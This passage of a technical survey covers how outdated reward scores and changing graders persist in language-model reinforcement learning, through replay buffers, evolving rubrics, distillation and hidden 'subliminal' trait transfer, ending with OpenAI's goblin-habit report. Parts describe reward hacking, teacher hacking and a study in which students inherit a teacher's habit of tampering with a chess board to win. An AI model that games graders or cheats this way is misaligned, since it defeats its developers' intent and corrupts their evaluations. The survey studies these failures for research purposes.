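| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The improvement is large for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row averages several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the larger reward model as both labeler and evaluator, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The whole procedure took only 104 minutes longer (653 instead of 549), because refitting a reward model is much faster than generating answers.

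It is less clear that the reweighting caused these gains. In a separate single run with Pythia 1B, the win rate was 59.6% with standard training and 68.6% after two corrected stages. Refreshing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced most of that improvement, reaching 67.5%. The theory of repeated KL-penalized training suggests that a refreshed reference lets the policy move further under the same reward. Weakening the penalty alone also helped, but less than the full method. A third corrected stage raised the win rate to 71.7%.

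The weights were also nearly uniform. Raw importance weights can differ so much between long answers that a few pairs would determine the whole fit. To prevent this, the researchers capped each weight at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001, so no weight can exceed 1.0023, and even a pair that has become $10^{43}$ times less likely keeps a weight of about 0.9. Such mild weights can correct only a small part of the mismatch, and the proof of convergence doesn't cover them. Less extreme flattening also beat standard training, but the results showed no clear trend.

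The method also requires the probability of every old response under the policy that produced it. A developer who generated the data can usually compute this, but the probabilities are often unavailable for a public dataset with responses from many models, including commercial ones.

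## Stored scores and changing graders in language-model reinforcement learning

An outdated score can affect reinforcement learning only if the training program still uses it after developers revise the grader. Most programs for language models discard an answer and its score after one or a few updates, so scores have little time to become outdated. That could change as developers seek to reuse episodes from agents that search the web or run code, since each episode takes many steps. Developers have also begun to revise the grader during training on open-ended tasks. None of seven recent research projects both reused older answers and revised the grader. Three trained on older answers with a fixed grader, and four revised the grader but trained only on newly scored answers.

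### Older answers with a fixed grader

The mildest form of reuse is asynchronous training, in which one group of processors generates answers with a copy of the policy while another group updates the policy. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* applied this to training with a reward model. An online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs of answers, was the most robust to answers from earlier versions of the policy. If a developer revised the grader of such a system, only the answers waiting to be used for training would have outdated judgments.

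*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) measured how far the copy can fall behind. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, writes several answers to each prompt. It uses the group's average score as the baseline and divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. In these experiments the answers solved math problems, and their scores depended only on whether they were correct. The researchers refreshed the copy every $S$ updates and varied $S$ together with the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each update. They found two approximate laws:

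$$\eta_{\max} \propto \frac{1}{S}, \qquad t_{\mathrm{collapse}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}$$

Here $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest learning rate at which training stays stable, and $t_{\mathrm{collapse}}$ is the number of updates before an unstable run loses its gains. With two small Llama 3.2 models, training was stable when $S\eta$ was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more. Stability depends on this product because it limits how far the policy can move between refreshes. In unstable runs, the refresh interval did not affect when training collapsed. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, collapse came after 32 updates whether the interval was 8, 16 or 32. Qwen3-8B, tested at one interval, also followed the second law but took twice as long to collapse.

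The researchers tested only a few learning rates, mostly with one run per setting, and recorded collapse times only to the nearest refresh, so the laws are approximate. As in the *Sampler Replay* experiments, the samples were old but none of the judgments were outdated. Lowering the learning rate, the obvious remedy, would make the policy follow an outdated score more slowly but would not correct the score.

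Replay buffers keep answers for much longer. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, built one for models that search the web, solve math problems or play puzzle games. Their method, FreshPER, stores up to 50,000 complete episodes. With each episode it stores the reward, the training step, a sampling priority and the probabilities that the policy gave to its own words. After each update on fresh episodes, the program makes two more updates on batches from the buffer. An episode's priority is

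$$p_i = \big(|r_i| + \epsilon\big)\, e^{-\Delta_i/\tau}$$

where $r_i$ is the stored reward, $\Delta_i$ is the episode's age in training steps, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps episodes with zero reward in use. The constant $\tau$, usually 500, sets how quickly old episodes lose priority. The chance of drawing an episode is proportional to $p_i^{0.6}$, so it halves about every 578 steps.

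The exponential decay comes from the ratio $\rho$ between the current policy's probability for an episode and the old policy's. When these ratios vary widely, a few samples dominate the update and the rest contribute little. A set of $n$ old samples is then worth only $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ fresh ones:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \mathrm{Var}(\rho)} \;\le\; n\, e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The inequality holds because the variance is at least $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}} - 1$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence of the current policy from the old one. Ma and colleagues then assume that the divergence grows in proportion to age, which they acknowledge is a heuristic.

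The table shows the best result each method reached at any point in training.

| Task | No replay | Replay without age decay | Replay with age decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered by web search (success rate) | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME competition math (success rate) | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban puzzle, easier version (score from −1 to 3) | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban puzzle, harder version | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
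| FrozenLake, a navigation game shown as images (success rate) | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |

On two other tasks, replay with age decay beat no replay by less than 0.01. Replay without age decay was worse than no replay on all seven tasks. The rewards came from game rules and known answers, so the stored rewards were still correct, and the harm came from the age of the samples. The best rate of decay depended on the task. On the easier Sokoban puzzle, the score fell to 1.50 with $\tau = 1000$, and with $\tau = 1500$ training failed as badly as it did without decay.

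If the grader changed, an outdated reward would affect FreshPER twice, because FreshPER uses the reward both to train the model and to set each answer's priority. The old version scored the 400-word answer from the first section at 2.0, and the corrected version scored it at 0.8. FreshPER would draw this answer 73% more often with the old score than with the corrected one, and age decay would take about 460 steps to cancel that advantage.

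### How a valid score leads to an outdated advantage

As the first section showed, an advantage goes out of date when its baseline moves, even if the score stays valid. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a model from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute that turns business problems into optimization programs. Each program receives a reward of 1 if a solver gets the right result from it and 0 otherwise. The baseline is the policy's current success rate on the prompt.

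Suppose the policy solves a problem 25% of the time. Before any rescaling, a correct answer has an advantage of $+0.75$ and an incorrect one $-0.25$. If the success rate later rises to 75%, the same answers have advantages of $+0.25$ and $-0.75$. A program that kept the original advantages would reinforce the correct answer three times too strongly and discourage the incorrect one only a third as much as it should.

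The researchers re-estimate the success rate without generating new answers. For each stored answer $i$, the program calculates $z_i$, the average change in the log-probability of its tokens since the batch was generated. The estimate is then a weighted average of the stored rewards:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i e^{z_i/0.03}\, r_i}{\sum_i e^{z_i/0.03}}$$

Answers that the policy has become more likely to give therefore count for more. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. After an update, $z$ is $+0.02$ for the correct answers and $-0.01$ for the others. The estimated success rate rises from 25% to about 48%, and the advantage of a correct answer falls from $+0.75$ to $+0.52$.

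The program uses each batch for at most four updates. It stops training on a group of answers if the policy has drifted too far from them, or if the estimate stays at or above 95%, or at or below 5%, for two checks in a row. The researchers compared this method with ordinary training, which used each batch once. After 80 updates, the model trained with reuse solved 24 of 93 test problems and the other model solved 21. Reuse needed 5,120 generated answers instead of 20,480. It used 82.5% fewer tokens, partly because the answers were shorter.

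A difference of three problems in a single pair of runs could easily be chance, so the saving is the clearer result. The experiment also had no version that reused answers without updating their advantages, so it doesn't show how much the recalculation helped.

If the grader itself changed, updating the advantage would not be enough, because the program would only get a current estimate of how often the policy satisfies the old grader.

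Because GRPO compares answers within a group, adding a constant to every score or changing the scale doesn't affect its advantages, provided one version of the grader scored the whole group. If a group mixes scores from different versions, these changes can distort the advantages. Suppose three fresh answers score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a new 0–1 scale, and they are grouped with a stored answer that scored 4 on the old 0–10 scale. The group's average becomes 1.375, so all three fresh answers get negative advantages. On the new scale, the stored answer would have scored 0.4, slightly below the group's average of 0.475.

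### Rubrics that change during training

The projects that revised their graders mostly used rubrics. In Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, an 8-billion-parameter model learns to write research reports with citations. A language model acts as judge and gives a report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. With $J_k(y)$ for the judge's verdict on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ for its weight, which is negative for faults, the score is

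$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J_k(y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

Each question has its own rubric, which changes as follows:

1. Before training, the program searches the web for material on the question, and a language model writes initial criteria based on the results. These stay in use throughout training.
2. At each training step, the policy researches the question and writes several reports.
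3. The language model compares the reports and adds criteria. Some reward strengths or newly found information, and others penalize faults such as copying sources word for word.
4. The judge scores the same reports with the initial and added criteria, and the program updates the policy.
5. The program removes any added criterion on which all reports scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps a limited number, choosing those with the largest spread in scores.

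The objective version can therefore change at every step. Training runs only one step behind generation, so scores have almost no time to go out of date. If the program kept them longer, they would soon produce wrong rankings. Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted criteria and a report meets both, so it scores 1.0. If the program then adds two more criteria with the same weight and the report fails both, its correct score becomes 0.5. A new report that meets three of the four scores 0.75, but the program would still rank the old report higher if it used the stored score.

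The fifth step may discard criteria that the developer still wants. In a demonstration with one question, some of the policy's answers unexpectedly contained Python code, and a new criterion that penalized the code made it rarer. If code disappeared from every answer, the program would drop that criterion. This wouldn't change the advantages in the current group, since all its answers would have the same score on the criterion. But if code later reappeared, nothing would penalize it until the language model detected it and wrote the criterion again. The policy could therefore lose a standard that the developer never meant to drop, which is the opposite risk from carry-over.

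*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one small set of criteria for all questions. Its search agents get most of their reward for matching a reference answer. They get a smaller reward for good research habits, such as searching for precise names, which are judged on two criteria at a time. A draft criterion must separate good answers from bad ones on the question that prompted it. After eight drafts accumulate, a language model merges them into general criteria.

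The program retires a general criterion if it barely separates the agent's attempts on more than five consecutive uses, or if its overall correlation with correct answers becomes negative. This correlation covers the criterion's entire history, so good early results can offset bad later ones. If it behaved like a simple average, a criterion with a correlation of $+0.4$ over its first 50 uses could go through another 100 uses at $-0.2$ before its overall correlation turned negative.

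In *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the policy learns to write both answers and the criteria for scoring them. A frozen copy of the initial policy rejects invalid criteria, and a separate frozen model scores the answers. The program keeps up to ten learned criteria per question. When the question comes up again, the frozen scorer applies the surviving criteria to the new answers, so the program reuses old criteria but never the scores they produced. Old criteria that don't distinguish between the new answers have no effect on the current score, and the program can retire those that every answer satisfies.

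*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also revises how criteria turn into rewards. In the paper's example, a response contains invented statistics. Adding a criterion about evidence may leave its total score high if the judge averages over many qualities, whereas a specific penalty would lower it. Every five training steps, a language-model agent examines recent responses and the components of their scores, then may propose several repairs to the grader. The program scores the same responses with the current grader and each candidate. It adopts the candidate that best corrects the failures without disturbing sound scores or removing useful differences between responses. If no candidate is an improvement, it keeps the current grader.

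This procedure recomputes scores for existing responses, as PEBBLE does after each revision, but uses the new scores only to choose the next grader, not to train the policy.

### Fixed and updated rubrics compared

Updating a rubric usually helped, but often only a little. When Shao and colleagues kept only the initial criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. For comparison, their full reinforcement learning run raised the average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6.

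Guan and colleagues compared three kinds of rubric, with three runs each. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science.

| Rubric | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 48.30 | 54.53 |
| Fixed | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Updated by a separate, untrained model | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| Updated by the policy as it learns to write criteria | 56.28 | 61.13 |

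Updating the criteria with an untrained model of the same size added almost nothing. When the policy wrote the criteria but wasn't trained for that task, scores on the two medical benchmarks were 3.55 and 3.82 points lower than with the full method. The quality of the new criteria therefore seems to matter more than how often they change. This may also explain the larger effect in Shao and colleagues' experiment, where a stronger model, GPT-4.1, wrote the criteria and could see search results.

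Liu and colleagues found that keeping tested criteria produced higher accuracy than writing new criteria for each question and discarding them after one use. The gains were 1.0, 2.6 and 2.7 points for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. But performance dropped when the program waited for 32 drafts before merging them. The researchers attribute the drop to criteria that no longer matched the agent's behavior. They did not test the system with only the retirement rule removed, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

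Li and colleagues found that their method improved the starting policy by 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 points in role-play. They also found that it reduced reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without the intended behavior. In their ablations, continuing to revise the grader worked better than using a comprehensive grader that stays fixed.

These comparisons measure the benefit of a better grader, not the harm of outdated judgments. A fixed rubric produces no outdated judgments, but it covers less of the policy's behavior as the policy changes.

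### The comparison that is missing

The next table shows what the systems keep and whether they recompute it.

| System | What the program keeps | Does the grader change? | Does the program recompute scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* | Answers from a policy copy refreshed every 8 to 32 updates | No | No |
| FreshPER (Ma and colleagues) | Up to 50,000 episodes with rewards and priorities | No | No, but it updates priorities for age |
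| *SLAI T-Rex-V2* | Answers and verdicts, for up to four updates | No | No, but it recomputes advantages |
| DR Tulu (Shao and colleagues) | Criteria for each question | Yes, as often as every step | No, it scores only new reports |
| ARBOR (Liu and colleagues) | Shared criteria and their past performance | Yes | No, it scores only new attempts |
| EvoRubric (Guan and colleagues) | Up to ten learned criteria per question | Yes | No, it applies old criteria to new answers |
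| EvoRS (Li and colleagues) | Recent responses and their score components | Yes, at most every five steps | Yes, but only to choose a grader |

None of these experiments replays answers after a change of grader and compares stored scores with recomputed ones. Such a test could train several copies of one policy with the same replay buffer and make one known correction to the grader halfway through, such as removing a bias toward long answers. The copies would differ only in what happens next:

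- The first keeps all stored scores.
- The second recomputes them, along with the advantages and priorities that depend on them.
- The third discards all answers from before the correction.
- The fourth stops using replay.

The difference between the first two would measure the harm from outdated judgments. Comparing the second with the third would show whether the old answers are still worth keeping once their scores are current. Another copy could rescore the buffer with the unrevised grader, since a language-model judge may score the same answer differently from one time to the next.

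The theory of averaged scores predicts a large effect. In the opening example, the policy keeps favoring the long answer as long as more than 29% of the scores it trains on are old. Suppose a system with FreshPER's default settings has been running for a long time, its buffer never fills, and priorities depend only on age. The share of old scores across fresh and replayed batches would then stay above 29% for about 700 steps after the correction. With revisions every five steps, as in EvoRS, the buffer could collect scores from about 140 more versions in that time.

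The test should measure the length and quality of new answers as well as their scores, because the corrected grader may have faults of its own. Results for rare kinds of prompts should be reported separately, because old scores could remain influential there for much longer than average.

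## Experiments on training new models from older models' outputs

Old answers still reflect an old objective even after a developer deletes every stored score. In the opening example, a model that perfectly imitates the best policy under the old version writes the 400-word answer 88% of the time.

If the length-biased version then selects the better of two answers to each prompt, it applies the old standard a second time, and 98.6% of the answers in the training file are long. Letting the corrected version choose has a limited effect, because it can only pick from what the old policy wrote. With four answers per prompt, all four are long for 60% of prompts. It takes ten answers per prompt to bring the share of long answers below 31%, the corrected version's own optimum. If the old reward had made the short answer as rare as one in a thousand, ten answers would include it for only 1% of prompts.

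### What an archive of answers preserves

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, measured how much of a reinforcement learning run can be recovered from the answers the model wrote during it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on math problems for 1,000 steps. At each step the model wrote 4,096 answers, and a program gave correct ones a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The researchers saved the answers in order, then trained the original base model on them without generating any new ones.

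The experiments used two kinds of replay. One repeated the original reinforcement learning updates with the saved rewards. The other was plain imitation, which didn't use the rewards. It made one update per batch to make all the saved answers more likely, including the wrong ones.

With replay using saved rewards, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose at first and then fell to nearly zero by step 100. With a correction for the difference between the two policies, accuracy kept pace with the original run until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered. Imitation followed the original learning curve throughout, with an average gap of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks.

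The next table compares each model's success rate with that of the model that reinforcement learning produced. The numbers are differences in percentage points, averaged over different numbers of attempts per question. The last two rows come from separate runs on logic puzzles and on school math.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | After imitating all batches | After imitating only the last batches |
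|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 (last batch) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME25 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 (last batch) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Knights and Knaves | 71.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 (last batch) |
| SmolLM2-360M, GSM8K | 22.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 (last 50 batches) |

Imitating the full archive closed about 95% of the gap on MATH-500, 83% on AIME25 and more than 99% on Knights and Knaves.

It seems odd that training works better without the rewards. Sheng and colleagues explain this with a formula for a single prompt. Let $\pi$ be the policy that wrote the answers, $\hat\pi$ the model in training, $p$ the share of correct answers, and $\pi^+$ the distribution of the correct ones. Apart from a weight for the prompt, replay with saved rewards climbs

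$$p\,\Big[-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^+ \,\|\, \hat\pi\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi\big)\Big]$$

The first term pulls the model toward the correct answers. The second comes from the baseline and pushes the model away from the policy that wrote those answers. This push has no effect while the two policies are identical, but once a small numerical difference appears, each update can enlarge it. Imitation corrects such differences because it minimizes the divergence that the second term increases.

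Keeping only the first term amounts to training only on the answers the grader accepted. Sheng and colleagues tried this with an image classifier. When they allowed many guesses per image, the classifier trained only on accepted answers fell up to 4.6 points behind the original. The one trained on all answers was 4 points worse with a single guess but came within 1 point with 16 or more. Training only on accepted answers therefore seems to make a model's guesses somewhat less varied, even when the grader is always right.

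The order of the batches also affected accuracy. With the archive in reverse order, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, while the model was imitating the latest answers, then fell back to about 57% as it imitated earlier and earlier ones. A shuffled archive gave a result in between.

The rewards in these experiments came from a fixed answer checker, so any conclusion about a withdrawn reward is an inference. Suppose a developer had dropped a reward halfway through the run. Replaying the archive in order would train the new model first on answers produced under the old objective, then on answers the original policy produced as it adjusted to the new one. The new model would end up with whatever habits from the old objective the original policy still had. Shuffling the archive would mix answers from before and after the change, much like the mixture derived earlier.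 Imitating only the last batch would leave out nearly all the old answers with little loss in performance, but it would still pass on any old habits the original policy had kept to the end.

The inference seems fairly safe because the imitating model copied wrong answers as readily as right ones, so it cannot leave out a habit that the developer no longer wants. The benchmarks measured only accuracy, not style, but on GSM8K the model's word-by-word probabilities also stayed close to those of the policy that wrote the answers, which suggests that it picked up more than correctness.

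A few leftover answers could be enough to pass on much of the old model's improvement if the training set contained nothing else. Training on 16 answers from the last batch gave the base model about three-quarters of the MATH-500 gain it got from all 4,096, and its accuracy was within 3.3 points. The new model doesn't need to share the old one's weights. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, learned about as much on MATH-500 from the archive as from fresh answers by the final trained model.

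### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that removing every answer that shows the old habit may not be enough to keep a new model from learning it. They gave a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers, computer code or reasoning. After filtering out anything that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a student on the rest, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the instruction. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the teacher's animal more often than did a control student trained on the same kind of data from a model without the trait. Misaligned behavior passed to students in the same way.

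The effect has held up in replications, though unevenly. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the number experiment with 10,000 sequences per teacher and five training runs for each trait, and tested politicians and actors as well as animals. With the open model Qwen2.5-7B, a student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait. A simple classifier could barely tell the teachers' number sequences from the control's, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

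Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. For a student that minimizes squared error, the argument is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student start from, and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights after a small training step. Let $J(x)$ contain the derivatives of the model's outputs on input $x$ with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$, and the student's first step toward them has the direction

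$$s = \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\Delta\big], \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta^{\top} s = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|J(x)\,\Delta\|^2\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever that change affected the outputs on the training inputs. This holds even if those inputs are unrelated to the trait. If $\Delta$ was a step toward a higher score from an old grader, a small enough step by the student also raises that score.

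The simplest test uses a network that classifies handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three more that have no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the first ten. A student with the same initial weights learns only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that these outputs share every layer but the last with the digit outputs, so learning them also changes how the network recognizes digits.

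Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this test 100 times. On average, the student classified 55% of the digits correctly without having trained on any, whereas guessing would give 10%. The student's updates had a very small but steady component in the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When the researchers removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still learned to match the three outputs.

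The theorem covers only the student's first step near the shared starting point, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee alignment on later steps. A teacher that has moved further from the start gives a clearer signal at first, but over many training steps the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change. After a long reinforcement learning run, a model is probably well outside the range where the theorem applies.

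### How far hidden transfer reaches

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits passed between copies of one model but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared starting point makes a large difference for this transfer but isn't strictly necessary. They used variants of Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters, that differed in their random weights before pretraining, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The table shows how many students became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and by how much.

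| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

All four results were statistically significant. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came only after enough training to damage the student's general language ability, so ordinary distillation may transfer less.

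Preferences may pass between unrelated models as readily as between related ones when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In one form of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probability for every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that a preference passed this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a comparison of Pythia variants, students that started from the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage. An older model could therefore influence a new one without writing any of its training text. Transfer dropped sharply when the researchers removed animal names from the probabilities, so part of the signal isn't well hidden.

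Researchers disagree about what carries the trait in the number lists. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network whose quirks only a near-identical network can decode. This would explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing a text destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in Pythia's lists with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in another model family, OLMo, so what carries the trait apparently depends on the model.

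*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts a model's internal activations toward some behavior. Canceling the shift in the teacher while it wrote the training numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Canceling the corresponding shift in the trained student removed more than half of the acquired preference. The theory also helps predict which traits transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors for four of 16 animals produced no preference when added directly, and students didn't acquire those preferences either.

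Transfer depends heavily on the training settings. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small matrices added to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and disappeared when all the weights were trained. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13% when there was no system prompt.

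The effect isn't limited to LoRA, however. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer when all weights are trained and the teacher gets its trait from a steering vector rather than a prompt, and Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia as well. Both studies also produced it with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought insufficient. Finding the right settings took some searching, which suggests that developers won't always produce the effect by accident.

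*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tendency to cheat passes from teacher to student. This tendency is closer than a love of owls to a habit learned from a faulty grader. In the paper's chess task, a model can beat the opposing program only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. The researchers used a steering vector to make a teacher try this in every game, then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Controls trained on numbers from an unmodified teacher, or from one with a random vector, cheated in at most 7.3%. But the teacher's cheating came from the vector, not from a reward, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly a habit from reinforcement learning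 would pass on.

Students also learned more complicated traits. One teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences used French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Another student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on its teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. On the hardest task, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, the student improved only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. It learned only the answer format from ordinary text. Steering vectors probably don't fully explain these results, since the best single vector for the neural network task did much worse than the student on unfamiliar inputs.

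Selecting training data may be enough to pass on a hidden trait, even if the teacher writes none of the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores existing preference data by how well it agrees with a teacher that has the trait, then keeps the best matches. Tang and colleagues cite this method as one of two that have passed preferences between different model families through filtered text. An old grader that chooses which pairs enter a dataset does something similar, although nobody designed it to transmit a trait.

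### Teacher hacking

Besides learning its teacher's habits, a student can drift further from the intended behavior while it gets closer to the teacher. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this drift teacher hacking, by analogy with reward hacking.

The researchers used a 3-billion-parameter model as an oracle that defined the correct behavior. They trained an 800-million-parameter teacher on a limited set of the oracle's answers, so it only approximated the oracle. A 250-million-parameter student then learned to summarize news articles from the teacher's probabilities on 200,000 of them, going through the same stored summaries 50 times. The researchers tracked the student's distance from both larger models on new articles.

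The student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance to the oracle shrank at first and then grew. This pattern differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would stop getting closer to the teacher on articles outside its training set.

Having either the teacher or the student write new summaries for every batch prevented the problem. Stopping after one to three passes over the stored data also prevented it. For a fixed number of summaries, the harm was greater when they covered fewer articles. Writing two or three summaries per article instead of one reduced the harm. The researchers conclude that the variety of the data is the key factor.

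Fresh outputs prevent the extra damage from training too long on one limited sample, but they would not fix an outdated teacher. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would be as far from the oracle as the teacher is.

Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, point out that if a developer collects the teacher's feedback once and reuses it throughout training, its errors persist, much as they do with stored scores. For problems the teacher failed to solve, they estimate which parts of the feedback are still worth learning. This improved results in math and programming by up to 2.7 points.

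Fresh outputs from the student also have a weakness, which *Mismatch Matters* (2026) calls student-induced teacher hacking. When the student starts repeating itself, the teacher is given repetitive text to continue and predicts more repetition. In one test, sixteen repetitions reduced the measured disagreement between student and teacher by a factor of 63. The student appeared to have learned from the teacher, but the disagreement fell only because the teacher was predicting the same repetition.

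### Visible and hidden routes

A new model picks up an old objective most easily from the visible features of an older model's answers. Sheng and colleagues' base model needed only a few answers to pick up much of what reinforcement learning had taught, and a different model could learn from those answers too. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that student models also copy the grammatical patterns their teacher models tend to use. But a developer who knows about a visible habit, such as long answers or the creature words in OpenAI's models (see the next section), can search for it and filter it out.

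Filtering by content doesn't stop hidden transfer, since the experiments begin with data that has already passed such a filter. But hidden transfer through text is usually much weaker between unrelated models, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples. Training successive models from one base favors hidden transfer. For a company that uses another developer's model as its teacher, as the makers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 did, visible habits in the teacher's outputs are probably the greater risk.

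Neither kind of experiment used a teacher trained on a learned grader that its developer later replaced. The students learned only from one or two teachers' outputs. In production, a new model typically trains on text from many sources and then goes through reinforcement learning with a current grader. That reinforcement learning could weaken an inherited habit, or leave it unchanged if the habit doesn't affect the new grader's scores.

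A direct test could train two teachers from the same base model, one with the old version of a grader and one with the corrected version, and have both answer the same prompts. Training one student on all of each teacher's answers and comparing the two students would show the total carry-over. A second pair of students, trained only on answers that both grader versions score about equally, would show how much remains without the visible differences. Training all four students further with the corrected grader would show how long the old teacher's influence lasts.

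## Reports from deployed models and public datasets

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the fullest public account of how one reward influenced several deployed models. The models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. GPT-5.5 still did this, although it launched after OpenAI had retired the feature that had caused the habit.

### The goblin habit

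The first clear signs came in November 2025. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

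Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in responses using Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. Part of the difference came from Nerdy's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, which told the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world.

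OpenAI traced another part to reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

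OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if the share of answers mentioning creatures rose from 2% to 8% with the prompt, it might rise from 0.02% to 0.08% without it. One would expect this if training changed something the model uses in both conditions, like the single bonus for long answers in the earlier example of shared parameters. The proportional increase also helps explain why the spread was easy to overlook, since the rate without the prompt started very low and remained low.

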